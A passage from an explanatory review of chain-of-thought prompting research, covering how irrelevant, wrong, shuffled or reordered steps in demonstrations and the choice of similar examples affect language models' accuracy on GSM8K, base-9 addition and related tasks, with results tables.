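| Irrelevant wording | Patricia will donate 32 inches of hair and wants 42 left, so she needs 32 + 42 = 74. She has 35, so it must grow 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 |
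| Both irrelevant | Patricia will donate 19 inches and wants 31 left, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21 | 21 |

Each of these rationales would be a good solution to some question. When both parts are irrelevant, each demonstration's rationale describes a different situation, unrelated to its question. The rationale for the question about Shawn's toys calculates a taxi fare, and the one for the question about lost golf balls calculates how much money is in Abigail's purse.

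Text-davinci-002 gave these results on the 800 GSM8K questions:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of the gain retained | F1 of intermediate steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 48.5 | 0 | 100% | 48.3 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 15.7 | 53% | 34.0 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 21.0 | 37% | 26.2 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 37.5 | −13% | 11.9 |
| Standard prompting | 15.4 | 33.1 | 0% | no steps |

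Invalid logic with the right numbers had lowered the same model's score by only nine points, less than half the drop caused by correct calculations with the wrong numbers.

The two separate losses add up to 21.0 + 15.7 = 36.7 points, very close to the joint loss of 37.5. Numbers and wording therefore each seem to contribute something that the other can't replace. If they could stand in for each other, spoiling either one alone would have lowered accuracy only a little, and spoiling both would have lowered it a lot. The close match is probably partly luck, since the gap between 36.7 and 37.5 has a standard error of about three points and the losses don't add up on PaLM. The match also depends on measuring losses in points. If each change instead removed a fixed fraction of the correct answers, independently of the other, the joint accuracy would be 48.5 × (27.5 / 48.5) × (32.8 / 48.5), or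 18.6%, but the model scored only 11.0%.

Chance would not easily produce the 4.4-point deficit against standard prompting, since its standard error is about 1.7 points. But the deficit may be specific to this model. Text-davinci-003 and PaLM each scored about a point above standard prompting with the same demonstrations, although text-davinci-003 lost much less than text-davinci-002 when only the numbers or only the wording was irrelevant.

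On Bamboogle's factual questions, where names take the place of numbers, irrelevant wording lowered the answer score more than irrelevant names did, the reverse of the order on GSM8K. The score fell from 45.2 to 34.0 with irrelevant names, to 29.4 with irrelevant wording, and to 23.9 with both, still slightly above the 20.6 for standard prompting. Bamboogle is too small to settle whether names or wording matter more, but the result suggests that the ranking on GSM8K isn't a general rule.

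### What the model wrote instead

Wang and colleagues read 20 of the solutions that text-davinci-002 wrote after seeing the demonstrations with both parts irrelevant. In 15 of them, the rationale was about something other than the question. Several topics recurred, including cats and dogs, and passengers on buses. The researchers suspect that these are common subjects in the mathematical text the model was trained on. With only 20 solutions, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths, but even half would explain most of the collapse, because a model that answers a different question will rarely produce the right number.

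Irrelevant numbers had a similar effect. The researchers measured the share of numbers in each test question that appeared in the model's solution. It was below 60% in both settings with irrelevant numbers and around 80% in the others.

So the model imitated the mismatch between question and rationale, though it hadn't imitated invalid logic. One possible reason is that the mismatch is a much easier pattern to copy. In all eight demonstrations, the solution ignores the facts in the question, and a model can continue that pattern by writing about any unrelated situation. The invalid solutions each go wrong in a different way, so there is no single bad rule to copy. They also all begin by restating the question correctly, and a model that starts with the right facts is more likely to continue sensibly.

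### The demonstrations also gave wrong answers

Relevance may not explain all of these losses, because swapping the numbers also made all eight final answers in the demonstrations wrong. The invalid demonstrations had only one wrong answer, and the shuffled ones had none. Irrelevant wording leaves the answers correct, so wrong answers can't explain its 15.7-point loss. They might explain part of the 21.0-point loss from irrelevant numbers, and part of the loss when both wording and numbers were irrelevant.

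Ye and colleagues' false sums make this a serious possibility. The sums kept the question's numbers but led to wrong final answers, and text-davinci-002 did worse with them than with standard prompting. Results on Bamboogle offer a little evidence against it. Irrelevant names made three of the four examples' answers wrong, while irrelevant wording made only one wrong, yet the model did better with the irrelevant names.

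Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, came closest to separating the two on the same model. They started with intact demonstrations and shuffled one part at a time among them. The 91.7% baseline matches their score on MultiArith, where standard prompting scored 33.8%.

| What was shuffled | What no longer fits | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain retained |
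| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | 91.7 | 100% |
| Questions | The question fits neither the rationale nor the answer | 73.8 | 69% |
| Rationales | The rationale fits neither the question nor the answer | 43.8 | 17% |
| Answers | The answer fits neither the question nor the rationale | 17.0 | −29% |

Shuffling the questions and shuffling the answers both leave a wrong answer under each question, but the results are 57 points apart. Each answer still follows from the rationale before it when the questions are shuffled, but not when the answers are. A wrong answer seems to do the most harm when it contradicts its rationale, perhaps because the model then learns to write out its reasoning and ignore it. In Wang and colleagues' demonstrations, the 21 does follow from 50 − 29, so the wrong answers are less likely to be the cause of the harm.

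Shuffling the questions also makes the numbers and wording irrelevant, as in the setting that scored 11.0%, yet the model kept 69% of its gain. This may be partly because MultiArith is easier than GSM8K. Shuffling is also a milder change, since each rationale's original question is still somewhere in the prompt, and a random shuffle of eight items leaves one in place on average.

Wang and colleagues didn't run a control in which irrelevant numbers lead to the right answer. For Leah, the rationale could add 19 and 49 to get 68, then take away 29 to leave 39, so that the arithmetic is correct and the right answer follows from the steps. Irrelevance would be the cause of the low accuracy if accuracy stayed near 27.5% with this control, and the wrong answers would be the cause if it rose towards 48.5%. Printing "39" after the steps that lead to 21 wouldn't work as a control, because the answer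 would no longer follow from the rationale, and Zhang and colleagues found that this mismatch greatly lowers accuracy.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose. It gave models a finished chain of reasoning for the test question itself, and crossed correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong answer line. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was right 95% of the time with corrupted steps and a correct answer line, and 40% of the time with correct steps and a wrong answer line. The answer line clearly mattered more than the steps, but the model could simply copy it. The result doesn't carry over directly to demonstrations, because their answers belong to other problems.

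Two studies of later models changed only the rationales or only the answers. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept every question and correct answer but replaced all the rationales with the one from the first demonstration. On the geometry problems in MATH, Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, scored 66.2% with 16 intact demonstrations and 67.0% with 16 mismatched ones. With 128 demonstrations, it scored 73.1% when they were intact and 70.6% when they were mismatched. This 2.5-point gap is within sampling error for a test set of 479 problems, although they treat it as a clear drop.

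In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) did the opposite and replaced the answers in demonstrations with random numbers. GPT-3.5 lost between 1.0 and 3.6 points in six comparisons on GSM8K and MATH. Neither change affected these models much, so the results don't show which change hurt text-davinci-002.

### Choosing demonstrations that resemble the test question

In the experiments above, each prompt used the same demonstrations for every test question. Many systems instead select solved problems that resemble each test question. Usually a separate model turns each question into a vector, and the system retrieves the solved problems whose question vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the test question's vector. Every retrieved rationale fits its own question, but those questions vary in how similar they are to the test question.

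Zhang and colleagues compared demonstrations retrieved for their similarity to the test question with randomly chosen ones. They used text-davinci-002, with rationales the model had written itself when prompted with "Let's think step by step". Accuracy on MultiArith was 82.8% with retrieved demonstrations and 86.2% with random ones. Retrieval did worse because the model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions. For example, one set of problems asks how long a chef will need to cook "the rest" of some potatoes, and the model had repeatedly calculated the time for all of them. Given those solutions as demonstrations, it repeated the error and answered 135 minutes, while with random demonstrations it correctly answered 63. Of the 128 questions the model had got wrong without demonstrations, it still failed on 46.9% with retrieved demonstrations and 25.8% with random ones.

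When the rationales came from human-annotated training sets, choosing demonstrations similar to the test question did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 48.0% with retrieved demonstrations and 47.6% with random ones. On AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra questions, it was 39.7% with retrieved demonstrations and 36.2% with random ones. Neither gain is larger than sampling error.

Later models show the same lack of a clear benefit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, compared no demonstration, one random demonstration, and one chosen by each of five similarity measures, from simple word matching to OpenAI's text embeddings. In percent correct:

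| Model and benchmark | No demonstration | One random | One similar (range of five measures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-13B, GSM8K | 41.4 | 40.5 | 40.7–42.6 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 81.3 | 80.2–81.7 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 80.0 | 83.9 | 82.0–84.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.5–95.5 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 32.4 | 33.0 | 33.0–34.6 |
| ChatGPT, MATH | 48.2 | 50.3 | 50.4–51.4 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 75.8 | 70.2 | 69.1–72.4 |

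In every row, the score with a random demonstration is inside the similarity range or within a point of it. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 3.4 to 6.7 points lower with a random or similar demonstration than with none.

Liu and colleagues also derived a condition under which a demonstration should help. Roughly, it is

c × (slope of the loss on the test question) > distance × (instability + k)

where the loss measures the model's error, the distance is between the demonstration and the test question in the model's own internal representation, and the instability is high if the model hasn't settled on a solution to the demonstration itself. The factors c and k don't depend on the choice of demonstration. If the model already handles the test question well, the slope on the left is small, and only a very close and stable demonstration can satisfy the condition. The proof replaces the model's attention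 mechanism with a simpler linear one, so it is a guide and not a guarantee. Still, a selection method built on it, which uses no demonstration when none is close enough, reached 44.7% with Llama2-13B on GSM8K. With GPT-4 on MATH it scored 75.2%, still slightly below using no demonstrations.

Similarly worded questions can require different methods. One of Liu and colleagues' test problems asks for the sum of a line's slope and y-intercept. Selecting by OpenAI's embeddings produced an example about the sum of a midpoint's coordinates, and the model got the wrong answer. It got the right answer with an example about the slope of a perpendicular line, which shares less of the test problem's wording but more of its mathematics.

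More recent work has found that selecting demonstrations for relevance can make results worse. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025), demonstrations retrieved from GSM8K's training set were no more reliable than random ones, and in some settings were significantly worse. Chung and colleagues tested five models with up to 128 demonstrations, ranking training questions by their similarity to the question asked. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, the most similar demonstrations did worse than either the least similar ones or an unselected set. When the task was to sort bank customers' queries into categories, the most similar demonstrations did better than the least similar.

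The solutions to the MATH problems came from the dataset itself, so copied errors like the potato one can't be the main reason. Chung and colleagues blame mismatched methods. For a problem about the altitude of a right triangle, for instance, retrieval found another right-triangle problem whose solution depends on 60-degree angles. But their evidence is mostly examples like this, and lack of variety may also be part of the problem, because close neighbours resemble each other. When Qin and colleagues repeated a single demonstration instead of using several different ones, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to 73.8%. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models also sometimes copy steps from a demonstration that only looks like the test question.

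In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make up its own examples before solving each problem. On GSM8K it scored 71.5% when told to recall relevant problems, 75.1% with random maths problems and 75.3% with questions about biology. They conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance doesn't. The relevant problems were harder, and when they checked 50 of each kind by hand on MATH, they found that the model had solved 62% of the relevant problems correctly, compared with 86% of the random ones.

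But another of their results suggests that relevance helps once the examples' answers are right. When they replaced the model's answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct, relevant examples scored 44.4% on MATH and random maths examples scored 40.0%. On GSM8K the two scored about the same, at 75.2% and 75.6%. The MATH gap is not conclusive with samples of about 500 questions. But a similar example could plausibly be more useful on competition problems, where the model may not know the method, than on grade-school arithmetic, where it does.

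## What irrelevant or wrong steps do when added to a good example

The ablations described so far mostly replaced good steps with bad ones, which also took away something useful. Adding steps to a good rationale removes nothing, so any loss of accuracy must come from the additions. The added steps also resemble the flaws in real demonstrations, since people and models both include asides and make mistakes when they write out solutions.

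Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, built a dataset called NoRa to measure the effect of adding irrelevant or wrong steps. Its tasks depend heavily on demonstrations. For example, GPT-3.5 got only 7.2% of base-9 addition problems right without them.

### Adding steps to a base-9 sum

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8. To add 86 and 57, the demonstration adds the right-hand digits in decimal, 6 + 7 = 13, then subtracts 9, writes 4 and carries 1. The next column gives 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, so it writes 5 and carries 1, and the answer is 154.

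Suppose the clean rationale has steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, where each sentence counts as one step. The noisy rationale is then

T₁, N₁, T₂, N₂, …, Tₖ, Nₖ

where each N is an added sentence that follows on from the step before it, and some of the N positions stay empty. A noise ratio r sets the number of additions, which is r × k rounded to the nearest whole number. Clean base-9 rationales have eight steps, so the easy, medium and hard levels (r = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8) add two, four and six sentences. The question, the original steps and the answer don't change.

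The added sentences are either all irrelevant or all wrong. These are typical examples:

| Original step | Irrelevant addition | Wrong addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10 | Thirteen is the atomic number of aluminium | 13 + 8 = 21 |
| Dividing 13 by 9 leaves 4, so write 4 and carry 1 | Four is the atomic number of beryllium | None |
| 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 in base 10 | None | 14 + 8 = 22 |
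| Dividing 14 by 9 leaves 5, so write 5 and carry 1 | There are five oceans on Earth | 5 + 9 = 14 |

The "wrong" sums are wrong only in base 9. They are all true in base 10, which the original steps also use to add each column. The sum 5 + 9 = 14 can't be read in base 9, which has no digit 9. These sums are therefore a different kind of error from 5 + 4 = 7, the false sum in the demonstration about Shawn's toys. Their faults are that they are irrelevant to the calculation and are written without their base.

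### What the additions cost

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three demonstrations, drawn at random for most tasks, and tested it on 300 questions per task, five times each. Besides base 9 and base 11, they used two other kinds of task. In the symbolic one, the model translates a command such as "walk right twice" into a sequence of basic actions, and the harder version has longer sequences in the test than in the demonstrations. In the family one, it has to work out, for example, that a husband's son's son is a grandson. Scores are in percent correct, with the average of the three noise levels in brackets:

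| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant steps: easy, medium, hard | Wrong steps: easy, medium, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 39.3, 30.3, 26.6 (32.1) | 23.2, 10.1, 6.0 (13.1) |
| Base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 19.1, 13.6, 10.7 (14.5) | 14.0, 6.7, 3.6 (8.1) |
| Symbolic, equal length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 28.1, 25.1, 23.0 (25.4) | 29.1, 26.1, 22.7 (26.0) |
| Symbolic, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.3, 7.2, 6.0 (6.5) | 7.0, 6.8, 6.0 (6.6) |
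| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 44.3, 42.3, 41.4 (42.7) | 36.7, 33.4, 28.3 (32.8) |

The baseline for the share of the gain retained here is the score without demonstrations, rather than the score with standard prompting. It is a stricter baseline because the prompt without demonstrations still asked for step-by-step reasoning. On base 9, the model kept 64% of its gain with irrelevant steps and 15% with wrong ones. On base 11, it kept 49% with irrelevant steps and 14% with wrong ones.

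With 300 questions, the standard error of a score near 46% is up to 2.9 points, so the losses on base 9 are far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences on the longer symbolic task could be due to chance. Random sampling of the output doesn't explain the losses on base 9 either. The main runs used a temperature of 1, which makes the model's choice of words fairly random. At temperature 0, the clean score on base 9 rose to 61.0%, but the score with the hard level of wrong steps was 5.0%.

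In a separate run, Zhou and colleagues added exactly one to six sentences to each base-9 demonstration:

| Sentences added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant, accuracy (%) | 46.4 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 34.2 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 25.3 |
| Wrong, accuracy (%) | 46.4 | 34.8 | 24.8 | 15.1 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Adding one irrelevant fact to each demonstration did not lower accuracy, but adding one wrong sum lowered it by 11.6 points. The extra length can't be the main cause, because the wrong sums are much shorter than the facts. At the hard level, a base-9 question used about 1,210 tokens with irrelevant facts, 894 with wrong sums, and 703 with clean demonstrations.

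Three other models showed the same order on base 9 at the medium level, although Llama 2 scored too low throughout for the comparison to mean much:

| Model (base 9, percent correct) | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant steps | Wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 30.3 | 10.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 12.7 | 88.0 | 72.3 | 21.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.9 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
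| Llama 2 70B | 1.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Gemini-Pro was by far the best at learning base-9 addition from clean demonstrations, but it also lost the most when the demonstrations included irrelevant or wrong sums. It kept 79% of the gain from clean demonstrations when the added steps were irrelevant and 11% when they were wrong. So being good at learning a procedure from a few examples didn't make the model good at separating the procedure's steps from the added ones.

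### Why wrong steps cost more here than on GSM8K

Replacing the correct steps with invalid reasoning lowered text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by nine points and barely changed GPT-4's. The base-9 examples keep all the correct steps, yet the loss is several times larger.

The obvious difference is the model's familiarity with the task. A model that can already solve word problems can ignore a bad solution, but GPT-3.5 needed the demonstrations to add in base 9. In one check, Zhou and colleagues gave it the same base-9 question 50 times without demonstrations, and it answered correctly twice.

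They also ran GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where it scored 84.3% without demonstrations, 87.7% with clean ones and 84.3% with noisy ones. The paper doesn't specify which kind of noise this was. The 3.4-point drop is within sampling error, but clean demonstrations had added only 3.4 points, so a larger drop would have meant that noisy demonstrations did worse than none. Clean demonstrations helped more on two less familiar tasks, which left room for a larger drop. On Blocksworld, a task about planning how to restack blocks, accuracy was 2.0% without demonstrations, 25.0% with clean ones and 13.0% with noisy ones. On a task about closing nested brackets, the scores were 12.4%, 40.8% and 29.2%.

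Shuffling gives further evidence that the model was learning a procedure from the rationales. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the questions, rationales or answers among the three demonstrations, so that the shuffled part no longer matched the rest. On base 9, GPT-3.5 scored 45.5% with shuffled questions, 34.5% with shuffled rationales and 35.7% with shuffled answers, all well above its 13.1% average with wrong sums added. A misplaced rationale still shows a correct base-9 addition from beginning to end, without a stray sum interrupting it.

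The mismatch also matters less when all the questions are of the same kind. The solution to one base-9 sum is a good guide to another, whereas a solution about Patricia's hair is little help with a question about Leah's chocolates. Shuffling lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points on base 11 and made almost no difference on the equal-length symbolic task. On the family task, all three kinds of shuffling left accuracy slightly below the 40.0% that GPT-3.5 scored without demonstrations, so the paper's conclusion that shuffled demonstrations are still better than none doesn't hold for that task.

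Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The symbolic task is about as unfamiliar as base 9, judging by the 8.8% score without demonstrations, yet wrong steps did no more damage there than irrelevant ones. For each of the other three models, the scores with the two kinds of noise were also within three points of each other. Unfamiliarity determines how far a model's score can fall, but something else must make stray sums so much more harmful than facts about aluminium.

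#### Decimal habits

The wrong sums, such as an unlabelled 13 + 8 = 21, might make GPT-3.5 revert to decimal addition, which was far more common in its training data than base-9 addition. If so, it should often give the decimal answer, such as 143 for 86 + 57. Counting those answers would test this directly.

The few mistakes the paper prints in full don't look like this. After one demonstration with wrong sums, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out the last two digits of 67 + 25 in base 9 and the carry. It then added an unnecessary sum, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and answered 203 instead of 103. After three such demonstrations, it found both digits of 57 + 26 but wrote them in the wrong order, as 48 instead of 84. In both cases it converted each column to base 9 correctly. In the first, it seems to have copied the pattern of the wrong sums in the demonstration, but two examples can't show how common either kind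 of error was.

The family task is also evidence that habit is not the only cause. Its wrong steps include "grandson's daughter is brother", which nobody would write out of habit. These steps lowered GPT-3.5's average score to 32.8%, below the 40.0% it scored without demonstrations. Gemini-Pro fell from 55.6% to 33.5% at the medium level, also below its score without demonstrations (42.9%). False sports facts similarly ruined an otherwise good prompt in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's experiment.

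#### Steps that change the running result

A better explanation may be that the most harmful additions give a second version of the result the model is working on. In the base 9 task, the column sum is 13, and the added sentence turns it into 21. Dividing 13 by 9 leaves the correct remainder, 4, but dividing 21 by 9 leaves 3. In the family task, after the chain is reduced to "grandson", the added step turns the grandson's daughter into a brother. A model that learns from such examples to keep working from its latest result will get the wrong answer.

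In the symbolic task, Zhou and colleagues made the wrong steps about a different word so that they wouldn't contradict the earlier reasoning. A demonstration that translates "walk right" may add that "jump" corresponds to the command for running, which is false but doesn't affect the translation of "walk right". This would explain why wrong steps were no worse than irrelevant ones in this task, but it is only an inference from three kinds of task, which also differ in other ways.

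In another experiment, true remarks did less harm the closer they were to the subject. At the hard level on base 9, GPT-3.5 scored 26.6% with facts from unrelated subjects, 30.6% with true but useless remarks about base 9, and 33.0% with remarks about the method itself, such as that carrying is essential in base-9 addition. The order was the same on the symbolic task. The damage from stray sums therefore doesn't come from their resemblance to the subject alone.

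A cleaner test would compare three added steps of the same length after 6 + 7 = 13: the decimal sum 13 + 8 = 21, a sum that is false in every base, and a true sum of unrelated numbers. If decimal habit is the cause, the first should lower accuracy the most. If the cause is the change to the running result, the first two should lower accuracy about equally, and the third much less.

### Whether the model can tell which steps to ignore

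GPT-3.5 seems to have treated the added steps as part of the procedure. With clean base-9 demonstrations, accuracy rose from 24.8% with one demonstration to 46.4% with three. With wrong steps added at the hard level, it fell from 11.3% with one demonstration to 6.0% with three and 5.7% with five. More demonstrations seem to have strengthened the effect, even though they should help a model pick out the steps that matter, because the real steps follow the same pattern each time and the stray sums vary.

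The errors were also consistent. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean demonstrations, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with the hard level of wrong steps. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, so most of the remaining ones must either recur or make the right answer too rare to be the most common.

Adding one clean demonstration to three that had wrong steps at the hard level raised accuracy to 16.1%, but one clean demonstration alone gave 24.8%. Even when the wrong steps were at the medium level, the four together scored 23.4%, still below the clean demonstration alone.

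Contrastive chain-of-thought, a method that presents the clean demonstration as a good example and the noisy ones as bad examples, raised accuracy at the hard level from 16.1% to 30.7%. Accuracy reached 37.0% when GPT-3.5 first rewrote the noisy rationales, given the clean one as an example and a warning that the others were "distracted". Four clean demonstrations gave 50.8%. So the model could remove many of the stray steps when asked to, but it didn't do so on its own while solving a problem.

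*No Need for Explanations* (2025) also found that models can learn from mistakes shown next to a correct version. The models saw pairs of incorrect and correct answers, with or without an explanation of the error. People then rated 300 rationales that the models wrote when correcting GSM8K answers. The rationales were about equally good with and without the explanations, and much better than those from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In NoRa, by contrast, the basic prompt doesn't mark any step as wrong, and the correct final answer suggests that all the earlier steps were fine.

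Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical account. It builds on earlier work that treats the model as inferring which task the prompt comes from. The true task θ* can be told apart from any other task θ if

Σ KLᵢ(θ*‖θ) > ε + ξ(δ)

The left-hand side sums the differences between the two tasks' next-token predictions over the tokens of a demonstration. On the right, ε is the ordinary mismatch between a prompt and the model's training text, and ξ(δ) is the extra mismatch from noise. ξ(δ) grows in proportion to δ, the share of noise, so more noise makes the task harder to identify.

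The proportional growth is an assumption, and the condition alone doesn't explain why stray sums do more harm than facts about oceans. The framework could perhaps be extended to explain this. A fact about oceans is about equally unlikely in base-9 and decimal addition, so it isn't evidence for either, whereas an unlabelled decimal sum is more likely in a decimal problem, so it is evidence for the wrong task.

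### Distractors in the question

Irrelevant material can have the opposite effect when it is in a demonstration's question and the rationale ignores it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school word problems. The sentence added to Leah's problem, for instance, might be "Her cousin has nine peaches." The solution stays the same, but the model has to ignore the extra number.

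With one ordinary demonstration, Codex solved 72.4% of the GSM8K problems that had been altered to include an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy rose to 76.8% when the demonstration's question also contained an irrelevant sentence that wasn't used in its rationale. The share of original problems that the model solved in every altered version rose from 6% to 14%. Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems hardly changed, so the new demonstration didn't make the model ignore numbers it needed.

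With no distractor in the demonstration, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information worked about as well (77.8%). A distractor in the demonstration therefore probably mainly signaled that some of the information might be useless, rather than teaching a new skill. Even then, for 86% of the original problems, at least one version of the distractor led to a wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues also found that on problems with more than two steps, four clean demonstrations made the model less robust to distractors than one did, probably because the demonstrations used every number in their questions and the model learned to do the same. This fits the NoRa results, since in both cases the model tends to copy how the rationales treat extra material, whether they leave it out or include it.

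### Evidence from newer models

Current models can probably do base-9 addition well enough that demonstrations would help little on the original NoRa questions. A fair replication would need a procedure the model can't already carry out, such as an invented system of notation. The 2025 and 2026 studies described below cover related problems, where the noise is in the question, the surrounding context or the training data.

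Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, tested models on word problems they generated with precisely controlled distractors. The distractors significantly affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, including on kinds of problem not in the training data. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that even random documents in the context can sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. Stronger reasoning therefore hasn't made models immune to irrelevant text, although a demonstration, unlike a stray document, is presented as an example to follow.

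The closest parallel to NoRa is in fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights as it learns from worked solutions. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) took 4,618 correct solutions with long reasoning and inserted steps from other correct solutions, such as a combinatorics step in a geometry problem. Models trained on these altered solutions wrote longer answers with more words typical of reasoning, but their accuracy was at or below that of the model before fine-tuning. Changing the content within individual steps lowered accuracy far less. Each inserted step was correct in its original solution but broke the connection between the steps around it, and the trained models wrote similarly disconnected reasoning.

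## Whether the steps must come in order

Reordering the steps alone can also make a rationale incoherent, if a step then uses a result that comes later. Steps that don't depend on each other can go in either order. Leah's solution, for example, could give the sister's 42 chocolates before Leah's 32.

Wang and colleagues found that shuffling their demonstrations greatly lowered accuracy, and concluded that order is one of the keys to chain-of-thought prompting. But their shuffling also attached numbers to the wrong descriptions, and it hardly changed the order of the calculations. The drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that order itself matters.

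### Order elsewhere in the prompt

The best-known result on prompt order concerns the order of whole demonstrations. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four sentences labelled as positive or negative, followed by a new sentence to label. They tried the four labelled sentences in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, and others gave about 50%, which is chance. The bad orders mostly made the model choose one label far too often. A math problem has no short list of labels, so a model solving one can't go wrong in quite this way.

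Reordering the demonstrations seems to matter less in math. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano and open models of up to 27 billion parameters with eight demonstrations. On GSM8K, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 points (seven of the 500 test questions) between orders of the same demonstrations, and 2.2 points between different sets of demonstrations. The best order for GSM8K was no better than an average order on MATH, and vice versa.

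Very long prompts may be more sensitive to the order of demonstrations. Chung and colleagues compared five random orders of the same demonstrations. As they added demonstrations, the spread in accuracy grew on reasoning tasks but stayed small on classification tasks. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the spread. Chung and colleagues also arranged the demonstrations so that the topic changed gradually from one to the next, which raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on a math task with 64 demonstrations.

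Other studies change the order of the facts in the test question. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, rewrote 220 GSM8K problems with the sentences in a different order but the same answer. Without any demonstrations, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. A typical reordering would probably lower accuracy less, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail and could use those.

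None of these experiments changes the order of the steps inside a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues swapped rationales between demonstrations, but kept the steps within each rationale in their original order.

### Five versions of Leah's solution

Wang and colleagues shuffled the numbers, the wording, or both, while Mishra and Thakkar moved whole sentences. The table shows what each method does to a slightly shortened version of Leah's solution. The last row applies Mishra and Thakkar's method for comparison.

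| Version | Rationale |
| --- | --- |
| Intact | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, leaving 74 − 35 = 39 |
| Numbers shuffled | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. They ate 35, leaving 42 |
| Wording shuffled | They ate 32, leaving 42. Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39 |
| Both shuffled | They ate 32 + 42 = 74, leaving 32. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. Together they had 42 |
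| Whole sentences moved | They ate 35, leaving 74 − 35 = 39. Leah had 32 and her sister 42. Together they had 32 + 42 = 74 |

All five versions end with the correct answer, 39. In the three versions from Wang and colleagues, the steps are false as well as out of order. Leah never had 74 chocolates, and nobody ate 32. Moving whole sentences keeps every statement true, and the only fault is that the solution uses 74 before the step that calculates it.

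The false statements are even more obvious in the demonstrations for Bamboogle's factual questions. One compares how long two people lived, and shuffling its names and ages produces the statement "65 was 69 years old when he died".

### What shuffling cost

On the 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 gave these results:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of the gain retained | F1 of intermediate steps |
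| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 48.5 | 0 | 100% | 48.3 |
| Numbers shuffled | 35.8 | 12.7 | 62% | 39.2 |
| Wording shuffled | 25.8 | 22.7 | 31% | 28.3 |
| Both shuffled | 23.1 | 25.4 | 23% | 29.4 |
| Standard prompting | 15.4 | 33.1 | 0% | no steps |

All three losses are far larger than sampling error, and larger than the nine-point loss from invalid logic. Shuffling the wording lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the numbers with irrelevant ones. Shuffling the numbers as well made little further difference. Accuracy fell another 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, and the intermediate steps scored slightly better.

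After seeing the shuffled wording, the model often imitated it. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the resulting solutions and found incoherent wording in 14. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from just under half to almost nine tenths.

The pattern on Bamboogle was similar but weaker. The answer score fell from 45.2 to 37.4 with shuffled names, 32.1 with shuffled wording and 33.8 with both. Standard prompting scored 20.6, so the model kept at least 47% of its gain over that baseline each time. The differences between the three shuffled prompts could easily be due to chance.

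### Order, or the pairing of numbers with descriptions

The order of the calculations can't explain the GSM8K losses. Shuffling the wording hurt accuracy much more than shuffling the numbers, even though it leaves the numbers in their original order, and in all eight demonstrations every calculation still comes after the ones it depends on. If accuracy depended mainly on the order of the calculations, the prompt with shuffled wording should have done well.

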